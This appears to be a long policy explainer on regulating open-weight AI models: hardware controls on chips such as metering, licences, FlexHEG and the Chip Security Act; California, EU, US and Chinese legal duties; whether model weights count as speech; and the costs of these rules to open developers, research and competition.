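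| Metering | The chip, with a key the manufacturer vouches for; a regulator reads the totals | The owner can't prove how much the chip has computed | An honest developer appears to exceed a limit, or a cheat appears to stay below it | Nobody checks the totals, but the chip keeps working |
| Expiring licence | The licence issuer | The chip stops or slows when its allowance runs out | An honest owner loses the chip, or a smuggler gets a valid licence | Every chip eventually stops or slows |
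| Switch-off by command | Whoever may order a shutdown | The chip keeps working, even if it is dangerous | Chips in legitimate use stop | Nobody can switch off a chip |

With the first two mechanisms, a manufacturer that refuses to cooperate or is no longer available causes problems mainly when new chips are made, while the same failure by a verifier or regulator affects every check. A location requirement enforced by an automatic lock would work more like a licence, because the chip would stop working if the verifier's servers did.

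Licences work against a smuggler who disconnects the chip, but they also make a hospital's computers depend on the issuer staying in business. If a licence covers 30 days of normal use, a smuggler can use a stolen chip for up to 30 days, and a hospital has at most 30 days to cope if the issuer closes. If the government chooses a shorter licence, both periods shrink. Anyone who buys a used chip would also need the issuer's cooperation.

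Stealing the issuer's key would do more damage than stealing one chip's key, because the thief could license any number of smuggled chips. The issuer also couldn't easily replace the matching public key, which the manufacturer would have wired into every chip. An attacker who stole a shutdown key could turn off whole data centres. Nvidia has opposed kill switches, arguing that hackers and hostile states could exploit them.

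### How much of this is ready

Ansari's review rates 20 mechanisms as currently deployable, near-term, in need of research and development, or speculative. Most forms of monitoring fall into the first two groups. Cloud companies already keep billing records that show who used which chips and for how long. Verifying a chip's location by software needs engineering but no basic research, though a version that could withstand physical tampering still needs research.

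On-chip metering is the main exception among the monitoring methods because nobody has built a working prototype. Off-switches are also still being researched. Ansari based the ratings on published work and chose the more cautious rating where sources disagreed. The ratings are therefore a fair guide to what governments can order today, but they would not include a secret prototype.

Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms, and that widespread deployment would take another four years. A programme that began in December 2026 would therefore reach widespread deployment between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Older chips without the controls would remain useful for some of that time. Control over manufacturing may weaken in the meantime if more countries learn to make advanced chips.

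A less ambitious aim is to make tampering evident rather than impossible. Ansari recommends this standard, which nuclear inspectors also use. It suits a treaty whose members let inspectors into their data centres, but a broken seal on a smuggled chip does little good if no inspector sees it. Scher and Thiergart think physical access can often replace technology that isn't ready. Inspectors could count chips and install cameras now, if the country let them in.

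### Rules that several parties control

A *flexible hardware-enabled guarantee*, or FlexHEG, adds a second processor that every instruction and piece of data must pass through to enter or leave an AI chip. This lets the processor count operations, save snapshots of the chip's memory and control which other chips the AI chip may connect to. A sealed enclosure protects the chip and the processor. If someone breaks into the enclosure, the processor erases its secret keys and can permanently disable the chip by blowing microscopic fuses.

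Two countries could use such processors to enforce an agreement not to train models above a certain size without each other's consent. The processors would connect only small groups of chips until they received a licence signed by both governments. They could also produce a signed record of the computation for each side to check, without revealing the model's weights.

Estimates of how soon this could work depend on how secure it has to be. Scher and Thiergart believe that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips. The designers of FlexHEG warn that high physical security could take several years, and that early versions may support only simpler rules. Ansari adds that the second processor would be a single point of failure, and that nobody has published how much it would slow the chip.

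FlexHEG's designers propose sharing control among a group of governments by requiring licences from all of them or from a majority. If five governments each held a key and a chip needed signatures from any three, the chip would continue to work even if two governments refused to sign or disappeared. If the chip needed all five, any one government could stop it by refusing to sign.

Requiring all five signatures for a shutdown command would instead protect the owner, because any one government could block the shutdown. A treaty that requires all parties to agree therefore needs to specify whether they must agree to keep the chips on or to turn them off.

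Shared keys reduce dependence on any one government, but a chip's owner still depends on the group that holds them. Ansari rates shared control of training runs as speculative. No prototype exists, and proponents haven't settled who would receive keys or what would happen if a signatory didn't respond in time.

FlexHEG's designers recommend building the second processor from published designs such as OpenTitan or Caliptra, so that outsiders can check them for errors and backdoors. But publishing a design doesn't prove that a factory followed it. An owner who finds a flaw also can't install a fix if the processor accepts only updates signed by the key holders. The manufacturer and key holders would still have central control, though outsiders could scrutinise them more easily.

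### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's software

The United States may soon require location checks for exported chips. In early December 2026 the Chip Security Act, which would require them, was not yet law, but congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the plan on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that his was the last approval needed to attach the act, and that Congress has passed the defence bill every year for more than half a century.

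Reuters reported that Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the Chip Security Act, had earlier wanted rules to track chips and stop unlicensed ones from starting up. The text that a House committee passed in March 2026 is narrower and focuses on detecting diversion. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes a requirement that, within a year of enactment, exported chips have a mechanism for reliably verifying whether someone has diverted them illegally.

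Under that version of the act, the Commerce Department could choose the mechanism from options that include on-site audits and location checks, so the act would not necessarily require any new control inside a chip. Rehman objects that it calls for "periodic" audits, which might give smugglers time to prepare, whereas nuclear inspectors can arrive at short notice.

The industry has been inconsistent about whether tracking is practical. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the proposed requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to questions about his account.

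Nvidia's actions support the view that at least rough tracking is feasible. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, software that monitors chips in data centres. According to The Decoder, the software estimates location from network delays, using the chips' confidential computing features. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* noted that it was optional at first, and smugglers have a reason not to install it.

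On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that rent out AI chips) outside the US to use the Fleet Intelligence software, which covered more than 100,000 data-centre chips at the time. The software combines network delays with other server data to assess whether chips are where they should be, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Nvidia gave no start date, and it will continue to inspect customers' sites.

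The requirement should make it harder for a neocloud to resell chips unnoticed. Nvidia can't use it to locate a chip that has left the system, but a chip that stops reporting gives Nvidia a reason to investigate. MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange that also publishes news, reported that Nvidia says the software has no remote kill switch. If so, Nvidia could not use the software to turn off a missing chip.

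China opposes the legislation and objected in July, when US lawmakers moved to add the Chip Security Act and two other measures to the defence bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). A remote off-switch would probably meet wider resistance than location checks. Ansari expects many states to reject a system that lets one country disable their computers, and such a system would give them a strong reason to buy or develop chips without it.

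### Data centres and home computers

The act concerns advanced chips sent abroad, so it would not affect someone who runs gpt-oss-20b on a laptop. A licensing rule for every data-centre chip would not affect that person either, whether or not they used the model lawfully.

The boundary between the two kinds of hardware is not perfectly clear. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* notes that some customers have bought large numbers of Nvidia's gaming chips and connected them to train AI, against the company's terms. A regulator could cover gaming chips as well, but the rule would then affect millions of people who mostly play games. A narrower rule would cover only large clusters, whichever chips they contain.

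Nvidia has tried before to restrict how consumers use its chips. In 2021 it added a limiter to gaming cards to make them less useful for mining cryptocurrency, but the limiter failed.

A rule meant to control small open-weight models would also have to cover ordinary processors, because they can run the same models more slowly. The licences described above can't exempt particular uses, so an expired licence would also interrupt harmless ones, such as a student's homework.

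### Whether a chip can recognise a forbidden model

A more selective chip would block one dangerous model and run everything else. To do this, it would have to distinguish that model from others, and the available methods aren't good enough.

A processor like FlexHEG's could check for forbidden models by calculating a *hash*, a short number derived from all the weights in memory, and looking it up in a list. This would catch an exact copy, but changing even one weight produces a different hash. A looser comparison might catch slightly altered copies, but it could also block a hospital's harmless version of the same model.

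Another approach is to monitor how a chip behaves. Ansari describes classifiers that identify AI training from measurements such as power use and network traffic, with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. That result comes from cooperative settings, and researchers have not systematically tested the classifiers against people who disguise their work.

Another limitation of these classifiers is that they only distinguish training from other kinds of computing. If someone fine-tunes gpt-oss to remove its refusals, the altered model performs the same calculations in the same order as the original, with slightly different numbers. Its power use and network traffic would be almost the same, so they would not reveal which version was running.

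A government could limit the connections between chips, which would avoid the need to recognise models. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links to one another and a very slow link to the outside. This group could answer text requests but couldn't efficiently join a larger training run. Improvements in training may weaken this limit, since Ansari reports that startups have trained models with up to 10 billion weights across continents at ordinary internet speeds. The limit affects who can train a large model, but people could still run any model that fits on the chips.

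Permitted models would be easier to recognise than forbidden ones. A FlexHEG processor could compare a chip's memory with a declared workload and stop the chip if they didn't match. But every model would then need approval, including each new version that a hospital or a student fine-tuned. Whoever kept the list of approved models would decide what people could run on those chips. Anyone with an older chip could still run an unapproved model.

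## Legal duties that assume a provider in control

AI laws often impose duties such as testing a model, labeling its output or shutting it down. A reader can check a proposed duty by asking who must act, when, and whether they can still do so once the weights are public.

The developer of an open model can comply with a duty to test it before release, but not with a duty to withdraw it if it proves dangerous, unless the law covers only the copies that the developer controls. A few words in a definition can determine whether compliance is possible, as they did in California.

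### The shutdown duty in SB 1047

In August 2024 the California Legislature passed *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. The bill covered the largest AI models, those trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations at a cost of over 100 million dollars. Before training one, a developer would have had to be able to promptly carry out a "full shutdown".

Until June 2024, the draft defined this as stopping the model and all its copies and derivatives on every computer that "a person" possessed or controlled, which could mean anyone. Supporters of open models feared that only closed models could meet this requirement, according to MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*. The California Legislature's draft of 5 June limited the duty to computers held by the original developer or by the operator of a large computing cluster. It also excluded models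 obtained under a licence that the developer neither negotiated nor granted case by case, as with most open licences.

In the simpler final version, a full shutdown covered training and any models and derivatives "controlled by a developer". The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* explains that a developer does not control copies of released weights that other people use, so the developer would have had no duty to shut them down. Publishing the weights would not have broken the shutdown rule, but the rule would not have stopped other people from using a dangerous model that was already public.

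The drafts also set a threshold above which a modified copy became somebody else's responsibility. In the June draft, this happened if the fine-tuning took more than 25% of the computation used to train the original. For a model trained with $4\times 10^{26}$ operations, the threshold would have been $10^{26}$. The final bill set a fixed threshold of $3\times 10^{25}$ operations costing more than 10 million dollars. Anyone who reached it would have become the developer of a new model, with a developer's duties. Removing a model's refusals can cost less than a hundred dollars, so the person who did it would have had no duties under the bill.

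Under the bill, the original developer instead had to test in advance what the model could do after others modified it, including by removing its safeguards. It could not release the model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or a derivative would cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. Harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not count, so the standard for release was close to a test of marginal risk.

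The developer of an open-weight model could have complied with this release rule, since it applied while the developer could still decide whether to release the model. It was also the part of the bill most likely to prevent a release. House Science Committee Democrats published a letter to Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, that raised concerns about the bill's treatment of open-source models and argued that there was little scientific evidence of mass-casualty harms from advanced models.

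Cloud companies would have had their own shutdown duty. If a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator of the computing cluster would have needed to be able to shut down the machines on which that customer trained or ran models. The operator could therefore have stopped some copies of an open-weight model that the developer could not.

SB 53, which EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup* describes as a pared-down version of SB 1047, took effect in January 2026. While the bill was before the legislature, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee proposed that developers disclose whether they could shut down a model under their control, but its version did not require them to keep that ability.

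### Hidden labels on AI images

California's AI Transparency Act addresses the spread of fake images, video and audio. It requires developers to put a *latent disclosure*, a hidden record of which system made the content and when, in everything their systems generate except text.

The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) began as SB 942. A 2025 amendment, AB 853, postponed its start to 2 August 2026 and added duties for sites that share models. Less than two months after the act took effect, SB 1000 replaced its rules on licences. CalMatters (2026) publishes the full text of SB 1000, and Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) compares it with the earlier law.

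| | From 2 August 2026 | From 30 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Those whose system has over 1 million monthly visitors or users | Any whose system is publicly accessible in California |
| Duty when licensing | Require licensees by contract to keep the disclosure working | Tell licensees about their duties under the act |
| What triggers action | Developer knows that a licensee has disabled the disclosure | Developer knows that an identifiable licensee has made the system break the act |
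| What the developer must do | Revoke the licence within 96 hours | End the licensee's permission or send a notice, within 72 hours |
| What the licensee must do | Stop using the system once the licence is revoked | After a notice, fix the system or stop using and sharing it, and report back within 96 hours |
| Duty to monitor licensees | Not mentioned | Expressly none |

In June 2026 GitHub, the code-sharing site, joined Hugging Face, Mozilla and the image-model developer Black Forest Labs in asking for changes to the revocation rule. They argued that open-source licences are designed to be permanent so that people can safely build on each other's work, and that a developer can't take back a licence after granting it.

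Bradley Kühn of the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports free software, disagreed. In *GitHub & other LLM-gen-AI Companies Urge You to Misdirect California Legislature*, Kühn (2026) points out that permissive licences such as MIT's let a distributor add terms, which could include a right to terminate the licence. "Copyleft" licences, which require people to share modified versions on the same terms, already end for anyone who breaks them. Kühn also notes that GitHub named no model whose release the law would have prevented.

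Kühn shows that a developer could probably have written a lawful licence. But a licence with a termination clause lacks the permanence that GitHub wanted to protect, and a company might hesitate to build a product under it. SB 1000 removes most of the conflict by letting the developer send a notice instead of revoking the licence. The act itself then requires the licensee to stop, so the licence doesn't need a termination clause.

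### What the developer must do when a stranger removes the label

Suppose a developer publishes the weights of an image generator under a permanent open licence, with the disclosure built in. A design firm in Fresno downloads the model, removes the disclosure feature and posts the altered copy online. Under the current act, events would unfold like this:

1. When it publishes the weights, the developer tells licensees about their duties. The act doesn't prescribe a form, so a notice next to the licence is probably enough. The developer must also offer a free tool for checking whether an image came from its system, or direct users to somebody else's.
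2. Until the developer learns of the change, it has nothing to do, because it has no duty to watch what licensees do.
3. At 9 a.m. on a Monday, a user sends the developer proof of what the firm has done. The developer has until 9 a.m. on Thursday to end the firm's permission or notify it. Since the licence is permanent, the developer sends a notice.
4. If the notice arrives just before the deadline, the firm has until 9 a.m. on the following Monday to restore the disclosure or stop using and sharing the model. It must tell the developer which it has done.
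5. If the firm doesn't report back, or reports that it has done neither, the developer must inform the state's Attorney General. The act gives no deadline for this step.
6. The Attorney General, a city attorney or a county counsel can sue the firm for $5,000 per violation.

The developer has to send at most two messages after the release, which it can do without any control over the firm's computers. The altered copy may still spread, but the developer doesn't have to notify someone who downloads it from the firm and only uses it, because that person hasn't modified anything.

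The firm probably has duties of its own. Now that there is no user threshold, anyone who "creates, codes, or otherwise produces" a system that people in California can access counts as a provider. A firm that posts an altered image generator seems to fit that description, and would then have to include the disclosure whether or not the original developer noticed it was missing.

If the stranger is an anonymous account, the developer may have no duty to act. The duty applies only to an "identifiable" licensee, and the act doesn't define that word. A username may be enough to send the licensee a message but not to sue them, so it's unclear whether a username makes them identifiable.

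The act forbids providers from making access depend on personal information beyond what is strictly necessary to comply with the act. Since it doesn't require developers to monitor licensees, they would find it hard to argue that they need the name of everyone who downloads the model. Read literally, the rule could also affect the identity checks that providers of hosted models use for tiered access, though a court might read it more narrowly.

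### What sharing sites must do

From 1 January 2027, a site that offers weights for download must not knowingly make available a system that doesn't place the required disclosures. The site can comply after a model's release because it can delete its own copy. If somebody reported the Fresno firm's model to Hugging Face, the site would probably have to take it down.

SB 1000 left this duty unchanged but greatly increased the number of models the duty covers. According to *SB 1000 everyone is a covered provider now*, an analysis of the August draft, sites previously had to worry only about systems with over a million users, but now have to consider any image model that a hobbyist has fine-tuned. The analysis predicts that cautious sites will use crude filters, block California or demand a declaration from every uploader, because examining each model would be too much work. The word "knowingly"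 gives sites some protection, but may also discourage them from looking closely at what they host.

The same analysis raises the more basic problem that the disclosure must be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove or tamper with", yet people who hold the weights can usually remove it. The act can therefore be read as either excusing open-weight models or banning them. The first reading seems more likely, because the disclosure requirement applies only "to the extent it is technically feasible", and because the act sets rules for licensees who modify a system, which assumes that some developers will allow modification. But a small developer who can't afford a lawyer has to publish without knowing for certain which reading is right.

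### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, partly exempts openly published general-purpose models. If a developer releases the weights and information about the model's design and use under a free and open-source licence, it doesn't have to prepare some of the technical documentation required of others. It still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data. A downloadable model whose licence restricts its use, as Meta's does, may not qualify for the exemption.

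The exemption from documentation ends if a model poses systemic risk. Its developer must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. Evaluation is possible for any model before release. Incident reporting works less well for an open-weight model, because the developer hears about an incident only if somebody reports it to them. The act also lets the European Commission ask a developer to withdraw or recall a model. Recalling an open-weight model would depend on people agreeing to delete their copies.

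According to *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models acknowledges that developers have difficulty monitoring open-weight models after release. It encourages them to concentrate on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to the people who build on their models. GitHub's coalition preferred the EU's separate code on labelling AI content, which lets open-source developers meet expectations by describing good practice in their documentation.

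The EU also bans "nudification" apps, which use AI to make fake nude pictures of people, under a rule that began to apply on 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). Such an app may run on an open-weight image model, but its operator can still switch it off, so regulators can hold the operator responsible. They would find it much harder to detect a person who made such pictures at home with the same model.

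### Proposed limits on open weights in the United States and China

Özcan and colleagues found in July 2025 that no enforceable US framework specifically governed open-weight models. President Trump had rescinded an order by President Biden that set safety standards and reporting requirements for developers of advanced AI. The federal government's review of new models takes place at the right time, before release, when a developer can still withhold the weights. But the review is voluntary, so a developer that expects an unfavourable result can decline to take part. Making it compulsory would prevent this, but would also give the government a say over what people publish.

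The government has used stronger powers over hosted models, as when it ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to restrict access to Fable 5. For open-weight models, officials have instead considered measures that could restrict American companies from using Chinese ones. *Responsibility follows control* (2026), by Dries Buytaert, founder of the open-source project Drupal, discusses these plans. More than 230 companies and organisations signed a letter defending open weights, and Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, denied supporting a ban. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good but wanted mandatory safety tests for sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

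What a ban could achieve depends on whom it binds:

- A ban on *publishing* binds the developer before release. It can keep a model private, but only if the developer is within the government's reach.
- A ban on *distribution* binds sharing sites and inference hosts. It makes a public model harder to find and, if the model is very large, much harder to run.
- A ban on *use* binds companies that have offices, auditors and something to lose. It would do little about a criminal with a copy at home.

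The US could not stop a Chinese developer from publishing weights, so it would have to rely on bans on distribution or use. These bans might serve a purpose other than preventing misuse, such as keeping a model that officials distrust out of American companies. But law-abiding users would be the first to lose the model. In *Where the Weight Lies*, Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026) ask whether anyone could implement a ban on open weights, and what such a ban would mean for countries that want control over their own technology.

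China can act earlier with its own developers. On 16 October 2026, it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers and offers simplified licensing for open-source exports. A licence for a new release would apply while the developer can still hold back the weights.

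The draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas, but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. By contrast, the US directive on Fable 5 treated a foreigner's remote access as needing a licence. Hosted access might seem easier to leave unrestricted than overseas deployment, since the provider can close it later.

### Giving each duty to whoever controls the decision

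Buytaert proposes a general rule for dividing these duties. Developers would be responsible for testing and for the decision to release. Sharing sites would be responsible for showing where a file came from and whether it is intact. Companies that build products would be responsible for what a model can access and do, and users for deliberate misuse.

For example, a model inside a coding tool might write a command that deletes a database. The tool's maker and the database's owner set the permissions that determine whether the command runs, so they are better placed than the model's developer to prevent the damage. Buytaert compares this with road safety, where carmakers certify their vehicles, drivers need licences, and in many US states a bar can be liable for serving a visibly drunk customer who later hurts someone.

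This approach avoids duties that nobody can fulfil, but it may leave no one responsible for a disaster. Suppose a developer publishes a model after reasonable tests, and two years later an unknown person strips out its refusals and uses it to make a biological weapon. The sharing site supplied the unaltered model, no company built a product with it, and the police never find the culprit. The developer is the only identifiable party that could have decided differently, and it owes nothing if its tests were legally adequate.

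Buytaert accepts that the irreversibility of a release is the strongest argument for restricting it, and would let a government block one in exceptional cases. The government would need clear evidence that the release would make catastrophic harm much easier than closed models and other tools do, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. As of July 2026, Buytaert had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model had crossed this threshold, but expected that one eventually would.

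Özcan and colleagues place the burden of proof on the developer. They would allow a developer to open an advanced model only with credible evidence that its risks can be effectively mitigated. They warn that the lack of widespread catastrophic misuse so far isn't evidence of safety, and that waiting for clear harm could be a serious mistake.

The two positions differ most when the evidence is unclear. If experts disagree about how much a model would help a novice make a pathogen, Buytaert's rule lets the developer publish, while Özcan and colleagues would have it wait. For a possible mass-casualty weapon, there is a good case for waiting, because a government can reverse a decision to block a model but not a decision to allow its release. The case is much weaker for spam or ordinary fraud, where a mistaken release does limited damage and the benefits of openness are lost during the wait.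 It is also weaker if a similar model is already available from another country.

SB 1047's release rule shows how a law could place duties only on those who control a model and still hold someone responsible. It required developers to take care when they released a model, including care about modifications that strangers might make, and required nothing impossible afterwards. Such a rule has to work mainly by deterring careless releases, since a fine would do little for the victims of an epidemic. It would deter an established company far more than an anonymous developer or one beyond the reach of the courts.

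### Whether weights are speech

Duties that apply before publication are the most useful kind for open weights, but in the United States they are also the most vulnerable to constitutional challenge. Under the First Amendment, courts are especially suspicious of rules that require permission to speak. A law requiring a government licence to publish weights could be such a rule if weights count as speech.

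In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unsettled whether the First Amendment protects model weights. There is some precedent for protection, since a federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Researchers also publish weights so that others can study them. But nobody can read billions of weights the way programmers read source code, and most people download weights to run a model rather than to learn what its developer thinks. Even if a court found that weights are partly speech, it could still allow rules aimed at what they do.

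Vagle argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections whichever view prevails. The Supreme Court set out such protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case. It required the censor to decide quickly, to go to court to stop a film, and to prove there that the film was unprotected. Under the same rules, a regulator could delay a release of model weights only briefly before it had to persuade a judge. The developer would not have to prove that its model was safe, so these protections fit Buytaert's rule better than the one Özcan and colleagues propose.

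A short deadline would be hard to meet if the tests took months, and a court would have to keep secret any evidence that explained how to make a weapon. A law like SB 1047 might face fewer objections, since it would have let developers publish without a licence and penalised them afterwards if they had taken an unreasonable risk. But it would still have restricted publication, and a developer unsure of what a court would consider reasonable might decide not to publish.

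## Costs to open developers, research and competition

A developer may be able to comply with a safety rule and still be unable to afford it. If the rule leads developers to keep their weights private, researchers and customers lose something too. People often discuss these costs together, but four of them need separate measurements:

- *Fixed compliance cost* is what a developer pays for tests, paperwork and legal advice regardless of its size. A regulator could record staff hours, outside fees and weeks of delay for each release, and compare developers just above and just below an exemption threshold.
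- *Lost ability to adapt* affects people who would have changed a model or run it on their own machines. Its size is the extra price of a hosted substitute, plus the value of any work that no hosted model can do.
- *Lost research access* is the share of experiments that researchers can't do through a hosted model.
- *Dependence on a few suppliers* shows up in market shares, and in how long customers would need to switch if a supplier stopped serving them.

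### A fixed cost for a large provider and a small project

As an illustration, suppose a law requires $500,000 of testing and documentation for every new model. A large provider earns $10 billion a year and releases ten models. A five-person project has a yearly budget of $1 million and releases one. Their costs as a share of income are

$$\frac{10\times 500{,}000}{10{,}000{,}000{,}000}=0.05\%\qquad\qquad\frac{500{,}000}{1{,}000{,}000}=50\%$$

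The provider would pay ten times as much but hardly notice the cost. The project would have to give up half its other work or not publish. If free tests from the regulator cut the cost to $20,000, the project's share would fall to 2%.

California's vetoed SB 1047 would not have covered such a project, because its cost thresholds were far above the project's budget. But SB 1000, the state's current law on labelling AI images, has no size threshold, so a hobbyist has to work out what it means just as a large company does.

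Compliance worries many developers who use open models, but it doesn't seem to drive them away. In a survey in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), 26% of 1,411 developers named security, privacy or compliance as a challenge, just behind the 27% who named infrastructure costs. People who had given up open models named these problems about as often as people who still used them. Operational difficulties set the former users apart. The survey covers the use of models, so it doesn't measure what a rule on publishing weights would cost the publisher.

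### What open weights save their users

Open-weight models have been much cheaper than hosted ones of similar quality. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) put the difference at 90% in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*. According to MIT Sloan, Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue found a gap of 87% for open models that reached about 90% of closed models' performance at release. Yet closed models had about 80% of the usage and 96% of the revenue in Nagle and Yue's data, ITPro reported. That data came from OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many providers.

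Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, estimates that closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI handled 62% of OpenRouter's traffic in one week of January 2026 but only 23% in a week of July. The closed models' traffic almost tripled over those six months, so open models grew mainly by winning new business. These figures may not represent the wider market, because OpenRouter's customers have chosen a service that makes switching easy, and the data exclude everyone who buys directly from a provider or runs a model at home.

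The price gap is also narrower for the best models. Taboga compares what it cost in July 2026 to run the same large set of tests on several models. This comparison accounts for some models writing far more than others to reach an answer.

| Model | Access | Price per million tokens read | Price per million tokens written | Cost of the tests | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Open-weight | $1.40 | $4.40 | $712 | 177 |
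| Kimi K3 | Open-weight | $3 | $15 | $2,437 | 33 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Hosted | $5 | $30 | $3,443 | 69 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Hosted | $10 | $50 | $5,631 | 73 |

Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, came close to the leading closed models in ability. It cost 29% less to test than GPT-5.6 Sol but was less than half as fast.

These prices are for using a model on someone else's servers. A company that runs the model itself pays for chips, engineers, maintenance and testing instead, as *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) points out. In Mozilla's survey, open models reached finished products 12 percentage points less often than closed ones, a gap that Mozilla attributes to poor tools rather than weak models.

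Price may also matter less to customers than the savings suggest. *State of AI* (2026), a study of OpenRouter traffic, found that a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. The study compares models of very different quality, so it doesn't show what one provider would gain by cutting its prices.

People who never use an open-weight model can still benefit from one. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) argues that a credible open release limits what closed providers can charge even if no customers switch, because they could. A ban on open weights might therefore raise prices for customers of hosted models, a cost that would be missed by counting only the users of open models.

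Some uses of open-weight models have no hosted substitute. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who diagnose diseased cassava plants using a model on a phone with no signal. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) gives the example of a search and rescue drone, which can't wait for a response from a distant server. Models like these are often small, so a rule that restricted only the most capable open-weight models would not affect most of this work.

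### Research that needs weights

Researchers can learn a lot about a hosted model by sending it requests, but they need the weights or the provider's help to study its internal activity or how it behaves after someone alters it. Hossain and colleagues couldn't have run their tampering tests on Fable 5 without Anthropic's cooperation. The case for restricting open models rests on evidence that people can strip their safeguards, and much of that evidence comes from research that open models made possible.

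Providers can give selected researchers access to their models. After an incident in July 2026, two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the behaviour of OpenAI's models, including one that OpenAI had never released. No rule about open weights would have allowed outsiders to study that model, because OpenAI didn't intend to publish it. But the provider decides who gets this kind of access, and it can change or retire a hosted model, unlike a downloaded one, before anyone repeats the experiment.

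There doesn't seem to be a reliable figure for the share of safety research that needs access to model weights. Someone could produce one by taking a year of published papers and checking, for each experiment, whether a hosted model would have been enough. Counting the papers that use open models would give too high a figure, since some researchers choose them only because they are cheap. If new releases were banned, researchers could still study existing open models such as gpt-oss, but with less and less confidence that their findings applied to the best current models.

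Even when a model's weights are public, researchers may lack information about its training data. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the training-data information that the formal definition of open-source AI requires.

### Dependence on a few suppliers

Three providers supply about 88% of the AI that US businesses use in production through APIs, according to the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026). Its author works for Reflection, a start-up that develops open-weight models. That share is far higher than the big providers' share on OpenRouter, perhaps because large companies take longer to change suppliers than programmers do.

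Taboga lists some of the things that slow a company's switch to another model: saved conversations, coding tools connected to its other systems, and prompts that staff have adjusted for one model. A large saving can still justify switching. Lindy, a start-up, reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars. The sudden suspension of Fable 5 in June 2026 gave customers another reason to want an alternative ready.

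Customers can leave a provider more easily if its model is open-weight, because several hosts can offer the same model. DeepSeek raised its output prices by 2.3 to 4.6 times in August 2026, Mozilla notes, and customers who objected could look for another host for its published models or run them themselves. But the weights are of little use without chips to run them. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers within days of launching Kimi K3 because it had run out of capacity.

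Governments have similar worries about depending on foreign companies. *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, observes that US partners may decide how to configure an AI system while its chips, models and cloud services remain under American control. Some countries have started from open weights instead. Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* counts six national projects, including ones in Denmark, Bulgaria and Poland, that used models from the French company Mistral.

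But many of the most popular open models are Chinese. Eight of the ten models that processed the most text on OpenRouter in August 2026 had open weights, and Chinese companies built seven of those eight. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, warns that adopting Chinese models uncritically would replace one dependency with another. Lawfare compares the situation to Ethiopia's telephone network, where the government lost so much leverage over a Chinese supplier that it later split the work between two suppliers.

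The comparison fits the services that a company sells around a model better than it fits the weights. A supplier can stop maintaining a telephone network, but Moonshot can't switch off a copy of its model in Warsaw. It can, however, stop publishing new models. Consensus Drift expects that many national projects would have to find a new starting point if Meta kept its future leading models closed, and CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* discusses the implications for sovereignty.

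### The July 2026 letter

The launch of Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 alarmed parts of the US government, and officials considered restricting Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July a group of companies responded with an open letter organised by Microsoft, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). By 2 August, 235 companies had signed it (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*), and a later copy lists about 270 signatories, including Nvidia, Amazon, Meta and Hugging Face. Google and OpenAI signed after first abstaining (Axios, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*), but Anthropic did not sign.

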